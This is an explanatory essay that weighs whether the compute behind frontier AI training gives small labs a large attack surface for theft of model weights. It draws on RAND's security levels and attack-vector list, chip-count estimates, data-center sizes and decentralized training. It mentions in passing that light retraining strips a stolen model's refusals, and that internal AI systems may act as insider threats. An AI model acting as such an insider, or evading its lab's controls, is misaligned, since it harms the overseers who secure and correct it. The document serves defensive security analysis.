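# Does frontier training compute give every AI lab a large attack surface, whatever the size of its team?

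## The claim that small AI teams are easier to secure, and the objection from compute

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The companies that build these models, usually called AI labs, train them by running huge amounts of data through a program full of adjustable numbers and nudging the numbers until the program performs well. The finished numbers are the model weights, and whoever copies them can run the model.

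The weights of a frontier model can fit on a consumer hard drive. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described those of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a single terabyte-sized file, at a time when the company had roughly 300 employees. Producing such a file is expensive. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the main public study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is about 750 words. Those models are now old, but the reason to steal weights is still that they cost far more to produce than to use.

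A thief also escapes the lab's controls. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, said in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the lab can no longer monitor what anyone asks the stolen copy, and that a little further training removes its refusals. A rival government might steal a model to save years of catching up, but Nevo worried more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible stays just as dangerous after the lab releases a better one.

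An attack surface is all the people, machines, software and places through which an attacker could reach a protected asset. An apartment's attack surface includes the front door, the windows and every roommate with a key, but also the building manager's master key and the company that installed the locks. Someone who leaves a six-person apartment to live alone in the same building removes five roommates from the attack surface, but the building manager still has a master key.

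AI labs have two kinds of exposure. Lab-side exposure comes from the lab's own staff, offices, laptops, accounts and code. Compute-side exposure comes from the chips and data centers the lab uses, whoever owns them. Either side can have insiders, meaning people with authorized access, including employees, contractors and suppliers' staff.

### Why a small team looks safer

A lab of thirty people gives an attacker fewer people to bribe or trick, and fewer laptops and accounts to break into, than a lab of three thousand. Nevo gave the example of a chief executive who is 98 percent sure that each of 50 employees with full read access to the weights will stay honest. The chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With ten such people the chance of a leak is 18 percent, and with 300 it is above 99 percent.

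The calculation is crude, as Nevo admitted. It is based on the assumptions that a 2 percent doubt about someone equals a 2 percent chance of theft and that each person decides independently. Better inputs would change the figures, but the risk would still rise with the size of the team.

However, the exponent counts only the people who can read the weights, not everyone on the payroll. Nevo said in 2024 that even the labs most serious about security gave hundreds of people access to the weights. He recommended cutting that number and giving everyone else restricted tools that do not allow copying. A large lab can do this, and if it gets down to twenty people with read access, it is equivalent to a small lab on this measure. The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. So part of a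 small team's advantage is that it avoids a painful cut in access that larger labs could also make.

Headcount matters more for algorithmic insights, the training methods and design ideas that make a lab's models better. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a lab can gather its weights onto a few guarded servers but cannot do the same with ideas, which are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. The more employees or contractors work with an insight, the more likely it is to leak. *Lock Down the Labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, claimed that a spy could learn such secrets just by going to a San Francisco party or looking through the office windows. A smaller team has fewer people who might talk at parties.

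Headcount doesn't include the AI systems that labs run inside their own networks, which have grown a great deal since Nevo's interview. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, argues that labs should treat these systems as a new type of insider threat. A thirty-person lab can run as many of these systems as its chips allow.

### The objection in four premises

The objection starts from compute, the processing power that training consumes.

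1. Training a frontier model takes a very large cluster, meaning many accelerators (chips built for AI calculations) networked so that they can work on one job, perhaps at several sites.
2. Clusters of that size bring in many outsiders: operators, maintenance staff, guards and cleaners, plus the suppliers of the hardware and software.
3. Those outsiders can reach the weights.
4. None of this shrinks with the research team, because the size of the cluster depends on the model and not on how many people design it.

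Therefore a small team inherits most of a large lab's exposure.

No published source seems to make the whole argument. The version above combines points that several people have made separately, mostly while arguing about something else.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 forum post by Ladish and Heim, explained attack surface using GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access to the models. The post also considered the cloud infrastructure that runs the code, which has long hardware and software supply chains. The kernel of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. Ladish and Heim concluded that modern AI systems are very hard for anyone to secure. They did not ask whether ten authors would have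 been safer than 31, but their example suggests that the smaller team would have had 21 fewer laptops to secure while relying on the same Linux code.

One commenter on the post, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, said those companies write their own firmware, maintain their own patches and employ large teams to hunt for flaws. The commenter called infrastructure security "pretty sketchy" for nearly everyone else. This argument is separate from the objection and arguably worse for small labs, since they would have the same machines to defend and fewer people to defend them.

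The nearest precedent for the structure of the argument is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence. It distinguishes attack surface that grows with the number of projects, such as separate security systems, from attack surface that grows with total size, "like the number of people or buildings". The objection has to treat people and buildings separately. Buildings full of chips scale with compute rather than with the number of researchers, so a frontier lab with a small team still has a large physical site to secure.

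Premise 4 looks strongest in the case of suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in the updates of one widely used software product. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organizations installed the compromised software, and that the attackers then picked more than 200 of them to exploit by hand. Customers with few employees could download the update too. The attackers picked customers that had something worth taking, and a small lab with frontier weights would also have something worth taking.

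### Who the attacker is, and which way in

Whether this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND's study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest kind of operation a system at each level can probably stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the list of resources behind each kind of operation.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough upper limit on the attacker's effort |
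|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
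| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up. A lab at SL2 has not planned for insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks such a lab faces. SL3 also places extensive requirements on compute infrastructure, since RAND wants the lab to monitor and secure its full supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4 the lab may have to change how its data centers are set up. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

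The same study lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector only if there was evidence of real-world use or enough experts vouched for it. RAND grouped the vectors mostly by method rather than location, so the third column below is an interpretation, and one or two rows could reasonably be classified differently.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Mostly | A typical route |
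|---|---|---|---|
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Lab-side | Tricking an employee out of a password |
| Bypassing the security system altogether | 3 | Lab-side | Finding a stray copy of the weights on a weaker machine |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Lab-side | Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Compute-side | Tapping a cable, or inferring a secret key from a machine's power use |
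| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Compute-side | Walking up to a server |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compute-side | Tampering with equipment, or breaking into a vendor |
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Both | Exploiting unpatched software on a laptop or a server |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Both | Exploiting a flaw in the login system of the lab or its cloud provider |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Both | Exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, or imitating the model by querying it |

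That makes twelve vectors on the lab side, thirteen on the compute side and thirteen on both. These counts don't measure risk, because military takeover counts as one vector, the same as social engineering (tricking people), which happens every day.

The categories also overlap. Attackers can bribe data-center technicians as well as researchers. One of RAND's examples of physical access took place in an office, the London branch of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, where attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that recorded keystrokes. Three of the five AI-specific vectors involve querying the model, so they depend more on who can use it than on the size of the team or the cluster.

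The list does support the narrower point that an attacker has many routes that don't involve a researcher. According to RAND, extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

### Three things the conclusion might mean

"A small team inherits most of a large lab's exposure" is ambiguous, and the premises support some versions of it much better than others.

It might mean that the small lab has as much compute-side exposure as the large one in absolute terms. This reading depends mostly on premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 has to be true only of some outsiders, since if it were true of none, both labs would have zero exposure. Even this modest reading could be wrong, because the small lab may have less exposure. RAND considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to the public, and installation on another organization's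 premises. A small lab that trains a model and sells nothing may keep its weights in one or two of these, while a large lab with millions of customers has to keep copies wherever it serves them.

The objection might instead mean that compute accounts for most of a small lab's exposure. This requires a strong form of premise 3, in which outsiders can reach the weights about as easily as the lab's own staff can. But people with physical access to a server can't necessarily read what is on it, and confidential computing aims to make that harder by keeping data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing. Even if this reading is true, it is a weak objection to small teams, because a large enough reduction in lab-side exposure would leave compute as the larger part even if no exposure had increased.

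To refute the small-team claim, the compute objection must show that a small lab has no security advantage at all. The four premises together don't show this, because they don't establish how much risk the lab side adds. The objection needs a fifth premise, that attackers take the easiest way in and that, for large and small labs alike, the easiest way is through the compute side. Nevo described security as roughly a "weakest link" game, which supports the first half of this premise. The second half has to be shown for each kind of attacker.

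An example with invented numbers illustrates the difference between these readings. Suppose thieves have a 20 percent chance of getting the weights through the compute side at either lab, and a chance through the lab side of 60 percent at the large lab and 10 percent at the small one. If the two routes are independent, the large lab has a 68 percent chance of losing its weights and the small lab has a 28 percent chance. The small lab is far safer, even though compute-side exposure is the same at both labs and makes up most of the small lab's risk. If the compute-side chance is 90 percent instead, the totals rise to 96 and 91 percent, and having a small team makes little difference.

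Both cases are consistent with all four premises. They differ in the chance that a given attacker can get from the machines to the weights. That chance is probably close to zero for an amateur with $1,000, but it could be high for a state willing to spend $1 billion.

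## How many chips a frontier training run takes

The objection's first premise is about hardware, and a single division can test most of it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Dividing it by the number of operations one accelerator completes during the run gives the number of accelerators:

chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

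Peak speed is how many operations per second a chip could perform if it never had to wait. Utilization is the share of that speed a real run achieves. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some break.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) that lasts 90 days at 40 percent utilization needs about 32,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Each H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second, or just under 10^15, so at 40 percent utilization it completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds). With a chip that peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, the same run needs about 13,000 chips.

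Those speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, which stores each number as 16 ones and zeros. Chips work faster but less accurately on shorter numbers, and on recent Nvidia chips each halving of the length has usually doubled the speed. The 2.5 × 10^15 figure fits Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forum post, *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (Nesov, 2026), gives the speed of one Blackwell die (the piece of silicon that does the work) as 5 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers. Each Blackwell accelerator has two dies, and going from 4 bits to 16 cuts the speed to a quarter, which gives 2.5 × 10^15 per accelerator.

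The table applies the formula to three sizes of run, all at 90 days and 40 percent utilization.

| Training compute | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | Blackwell, 16-bit | Blackwell, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 16,000 | 13,000 | 6,400 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 163,000 | 81,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 488,000 | 244,000 | 193,000 | 96,000 |

The highest count is about 76 times the lowest. Utilization matters less, since lowering it from 40 percent to 30 percent raises every count by a third.

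Running for 180 days instead of 90 halves every chip count, so 16,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic in half a year. But training methods improve in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a rival could wait 90 days, adopt the better methods and match the result with a 90-day run on about 21,000 H100s, finishing on the same day. Compared with that run, the 180-day run saves less than a quarter of the chips rather than half.

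Labs have made their training runs longer anyway. Epoch AI's *Training Compute Decomposition*, an analysis of past runs by a research group that tracks AI, found that each year the typical run became 1.53 times as long and used 1.69 times as many chips, which were 1.41 times as fast. Runs can't keep getting longer, because at that rate a 90-day run becomes a year-long run in just over three years. After that, training compute can grow only through more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

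### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Outsiders have mostly had to guess how much compute the best models take. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP each. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude and that many of the models used far less than 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026).

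By the formula, most of these models needed at most 32,500 H100s, or 13,000 Blackwell chips, for 90 days. These counts measure compute rather than the actual chips used, because Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

The number came from the people best placed to know it, and although Anthropic had a reason to publicize it, that seems a poor reason to make it up. California and New York both use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold in their frontier AI laws, and 机器之心 noted that the company had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25.

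The disclosure applies only to "most" released models, and any exceptions are most likely the largest ones. It also excludes the compute behind Anthropic's unreleased models. According to 机器之心, one unreleased model from November scored 186.3 on the company's internal capability index, while Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4.

Within a day, backslashN (2026) called the news very bad for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, since a dangerous model might not need one. The comment appeared in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. backslashN also passed on a clarification that the figure includes post-training, the stages of training that follow the initial pass over huge amounts of text.

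Vladimir Nesov, whose chip speeds appear above, replied to backslashN's post with a revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 family. The earlier guess was 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on about 50,000 H100s, and the new one was the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The formula reproduces both. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilization, 50,000 H100s complete about 3.1 × 10^26 8-bit operations, and 25,000 complete about 7.7 × 10^25 16-bit operations, which is just under Anthropic's ceiling. The operations fell by three quarters but the chips only by half, because an H100 does 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones.

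A FLOP count doesn't determine the number of chips unless the precision is also known, and Nesov treated the precision behind Anthropic's figure as unknown. If the training used 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP would take only about 16,000 H100s.

Estimates for the largest runs are higher and less certain. Before the disclosure, Nesov guessed that the biggest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, would take 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or about 167,000 Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic. In a reply after the disclosure, Nesov assumed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, another of Anthropic's largest models, which would take about 39,000 of these chips. These are one commentator's guesses, and Nesov's FLOP guess for the Opus models had been too high by a factor of about four.

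Nesov also expected Anthropic's next big run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The earlier guess was 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit. Nesov puts 8-bit arithmetic at 4.4 times the speed of 16-bit on Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, so the new estimate implies a slightly larger cluster despite using a quarter of the FLOP. By Nesov's figures for a Rubin die, the old estimate comes to about 110,000 chips and the new one to about 120,000.

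### The compute that the final run leaves out

Even an accurate figure for the final run understates what a lab needs to produce the model. Kaplan, who disclosed the low number, also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. 机器之心 explains that labs still need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is scored on how well it does.

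*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about threefold a year.

A rental deal gives a rough upper limit on the cost of one run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data center with the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of a second one. If the whole bill were for the first data center, the equivalent of one H100 would cost about $5.70 an hour. The true price was presumably lower, since the bill also covered part of the second. At $5.70 an hour, a 10^26 run, which takes about 70 million such hours, would cost about $400 million, or 4 percent of what Anthropic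 spent in a quarter.

Counting chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that by the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic probably had more than a million. A training run on 32,500 chips would use about 3 percent of a million.

Much of the other 97 percent goes to answering customers' questions rather than to research, and a lab with no customers wouldn't need that part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives some figures on how the company divides its research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and research that AI systems drove themselves took about 12 percent. Neither figure separates final runs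 from experiments, so they can't show how large the hidden part is.

Some of the hidden compute goes into making other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI gave the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance and took only 3 percent as much compute to train, though the teacher had to be trained first. Nesov suspects that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, a run of under 10^26 FLOP depended on a bigger one.

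Generating synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) can also use a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it came to about a quarter of the compute budget for pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), though Epoch AI considers phi-4 an extreme case. Labs also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the usual accounting leaves them out.

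Estimates of training compute differ in whether they include reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure does, but Nesov's 1.3 × 10^27 covers only pretraining. Leaving out reinforcement learning used to make little difference, because pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. By 2025, however, the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing tenfold every three to five months. This training made models much more capable. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index, as 机器之心 reported.

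Failed runs also use chips. A lab that abandons a run halfway and starts again uses one and a half times the compute in its published figure.

All this adds to the chip-hours a lab needs, but not necessarily to the number of chips it needs at once. A lab that owns 32,500 H100s and spends 90 days on its final run has 275 days of the year left, enough for experiments that use three times as much compute as the final run. Anthropic and OpenAI need far more chips partly because they run experiments, train new models and serve customers at the same time. A small lab could do these things in turn, though it would release models less often.

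### Whether a small team could run fewer experiments

A team of thirty can't think up as many experiments as a team of three thousand, so it might get by with less research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model of this relationship, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had proposed. The rate of progress in AI software is proportional to

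(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a lab with a tenth of a rival's research compute and the same labor progresses at 35 percent of the rival's speed. With a tenth of the labor and the same compute, it progresses at 28 percent, and with a tenth of both, at 10 percent. A lab with a tenth of the compute would need about 6.6 times the rival's labor to keep up, which a small team doesn't have.

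The exponents are assumptions, and labor depends on skill as well as headcount, so thirty excellent researchers may do the work of a hundred average ones. But the reasoning behind the formula is hard to dispute. As Tadepalli puts it, researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

They can't always find out with small tests, either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes training methods that help little or even do harm in small runs but are worth using in large ones. Davidson's example, with invented numbers, is a model design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A lab that tested it only at the smaller scale might reject it.

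Suppose a lab tests each new method at a hundredth of the final scale. For a 10^26 FLOP run, each test takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 2,900 H100s running for ten days. A hundred such tests use as much compute as the final run. A small team with good judgment might need only twenty. Talent probably saves the most hardware by reducing the number of tests, but it doesn't shrink the final run.

AI systems can also supply the missing labor. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), another Chinese news report, relayed Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. A thirty-person lab could rely on such systems even more heavily. But they run on accelerators, so the lab would be replacing people with chips, and compute would make up a larger share of its exposure as its staff got smaller.

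Premise 4 of the objection holds that compute does not shrink with the team. That is true of the final training run but only partly true of research compute, because a lab with fewer researchers has fewer ideas to test and less reason to buy chips to test them, unless AI systems take the researchers' place.

A team can also skip many experiments by reading published papers, hiring people who know what worked elsewhere, or starting from a model whose weights are public. That may be enough to get near the frontier, but going past it means testing things that nobody has tried.

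### Cheaper models and a moving frontier

Better methods can reduce the compute in the numerator of the chip formula. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* defines an efficiency gain as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given capability. A lab that keeps its compute constant can use the same gain to reach a higher capability.

At the sixfold yearly rate from Ho and colleagues, a capability that takes 32,500 H100s today would take about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two years. Other estimates range widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, despite its title, gave an overall estimate of a factor of 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200. Across that range, the same capability would take between about 16,000 and about 160 H100s after a year.

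*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower gains. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy tests. Better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two gains amount to about a 44-fold improvement in six years, or a little less than doubling every year.

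However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26. At that scale, methods of the kind Davidson describes would barely have a visible effect. They also left out post-training and anything the labs keep secret. The biggest gains came from data anyone could download, which is encouraging for a small lab.

Efficiency gains help a lab match last year's best model much more than they help it match this year's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text after pretraining had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. On Anthropic's capability index, Claude Fable 5 scored 169.9 in June, and the unreleased model scored 186.3 in November. A small lab that spent those months reducing the cost of training a model like Fable 5 would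 have ended up well behind.

For most of AI's recent history, frontier training runs also grew, so labs used their efficiency gains to improve capability and bought more chips as well. But Kaplan wrote, as 机器之心 reported, that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even with no limit on the speed of its internal research. If that is right, the cluster needed for a final run will shrink with each new generation of chips. However, the internal research that produces better methods also takes compute, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

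### When "tens of thousands of accelerators" is right

"Tens of thousands of chips" fits a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s. It also fits a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run on Blackwell chips, in either 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, and its largest may have needed a few times that much, so the phrase is a fair description of much of that year's frontier.

This chip count is too low for a training run above 10^27 FLOP, which takes more than 100,000 Blackwell chips in 16-bit arithmetic. Whether one data center can hold that many is a separate question. The count is far too low for a leading lab's whole fleet, which also has to run experiments and serve customers.

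That number is too high for a lab that has the newest chips and plans a modest training run. By Nesov's figures, a 10^26 FLOP run on Rubin chips takes about 8,000 accelerators in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1,800 in 8-bit. A lab willing to wait six months could do the 8-bit run with about 900, if it can get them.

The low end matters most for the objection, because a small lab would want to use as few chips as possible. Nvidia puts 72 of these accelerators in a rack, so 1,800 of them fill 25 racks. Nesov puts the power draw of a Rubin rack at 225 kilowatts, so 25 racks would draw more than 5 megawatts before cooling. That is a much smaller site than the objection implies, and a few dozen people might be able to run it. It is still too much for an office server room, so even a frontier lab using the fewest chips needs an industrial building with its own power and cooling equipment, and someone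 to maintain it.

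## Whether training must be spread over several data centers

Part of the objection's first premise is that a training cluster may span several sites. Each extra site would be another place to guard, so a lab that can train at one site has a smaller attack surface. The largest data centers of late 2026 are big enough for nearly any training run a lab is likely to attempt soon.

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and other records to estimate the size of AI data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, is the largest, at 1,475,000. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene has 1,019,000. Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, each have between 769,000 and 818,000.

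By the chip formula, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,500 H100s, or about 2 percent of Colossus 2. A run of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big model, takes 488,000 H100s and would fit in any of the five data centers.

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Fairwater Atlanta's computing power were lower by that factor, the site would still have about 549,000 H100-equivalents. But a single training run may not get the whole site, since several customers and jobs can share it. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, so one site can be a campus of buildings connected by cables.

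The largest sites have been growing faster than the clusters used for training runs. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis of training runs implies that the computing power behind a typical run grew about 2.4-fold a year. If both trends continue, training runs will fit more easily on one site.

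### What pushes a run onto several sites

Power is the main reason to split a run. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs about 196 kilowatts, including cooling. At that rate, the 10^26 run would draw about 35 megawatts and the 1.5 × 10^27 run about 525. The same analysis lists 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Judging by spare capacity alone, any of these plants could power the smaller run, and four of them could power the larger one.

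A single site becomes hard to power at several gigawatts. Epoch AI expected training clusters to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continued, and the head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that even 5 gigawatts in one place would "take some work". Epoch AI concluded that companies would build the biggest single campuses they could power and split training runs only when they had to. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) also expected large runs to stay in a few large data centers unless a treaty gave someone a reason to hide them.

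A company may also have to split a run because its chips are not all in the same place. None of the sites that Epoch AI lists under Google's name had more than about 310,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2026, so Google would have needed at least two of them to finish a 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP run in 90 days.

That may help explain why Google has the longest public record of training this way. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across multiple data centers, though it is unclear how many there were or how far apart. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, probably two to four, Epoch AI estimates. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes Google clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, each with several campuses.

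Microsoft has announced a network meant for training across distant regions. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that the actions of Microsoft and OpenAI suggest they have worked out how to train this way. Patel pointed to Microsoft's deals with fiber companies, worth more than $10 billion. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, using a model with 340 billion parameters (weights).

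These companies want clusters larger than one site can hold, or want to use chips they already have elsewhere. Neither reason applies to a lab that needs 32,500 H100s and can get them in one place.

### What has to cross the link

The usual way to split a run between sites is data parallelism, which repeats four steps:

1. Each site holds a complete copy of the model and takes a share of the next batch of training data.
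2. Its chips calculate a gradient, which has one number for every weight and shows which way to nudge that weight.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

A gradient is about as large as the model. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 terabytes, and each site has to send and receive about that much at every training step.

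A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 27 minutes to carry 2 terabytes. In Epoch AI's worked example of a very large run, one step takes about five seconds. The exchange must finish within a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 percent to that time. For a trillion parameters, this requires a link of 64 terabits per second, about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable.

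Large companies can afford such links. Epoch AI estimated that a network for a model 72 times as big, with 23 sites on 4,800 kilometers of fiber, would cost about $410 million. That was less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, excluding chips. Distance adds little delay, since light travels the full 4,800 kilometers in 24 milliseconds.

Labs that can't lay their own fiber can have the sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for H steps, then shares only the difference between its new weights and the ones it started from. The sites average these differences and use the average to update the common model. Total traffic falls by a factor of H. With 500 local steps, the 2 terabytes cross the link once every 42 minutes instead of every five seconds, and the 10-gigabit connection can just about keep up if the chips keep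 working during the transfer.

The original DiLoCo still sends everything at once. Its successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in fragments at different times, which lowers the peak bandwidth. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 also cuts the traffic by a factor of four.

Quality falls somewhat because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight lowered quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites has the same proportional effect, two sites would need about 14 percent more compute to match one.

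Newer results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, by Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), compared training on eight separate groups of chips with ordinary training, using models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and the scores were about equal at each size. The groups don't wait for each other, so a broken chip stalls only its own group. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can drop broken machines. A lab might want to use this method even at a single site, to cope with failures.

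### The largest low-communication runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet. The communities publish more, so they account for most of the known runs.

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | How it cut traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | Approved participants on the internet | Sends only the most important parts of each update |
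| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time, at least 70 in all | 30 local steps, then compression by a factor of 146 |
| Google DeepMind's test, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | Local steps, with the model sent in fragments |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | Five US data centers | Compresses the signals between parts of the model 64-fold |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete of these. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. The model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a two-hundredth of 10^26.

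Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reported that Google's test used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Orion-100B is bigger but has barely been trained. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes a two-day trial on 48 chips that covered 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. 0G, a company that promotes a competing method called DiLoCoX, puts that method's scale at 107 billion parameters.

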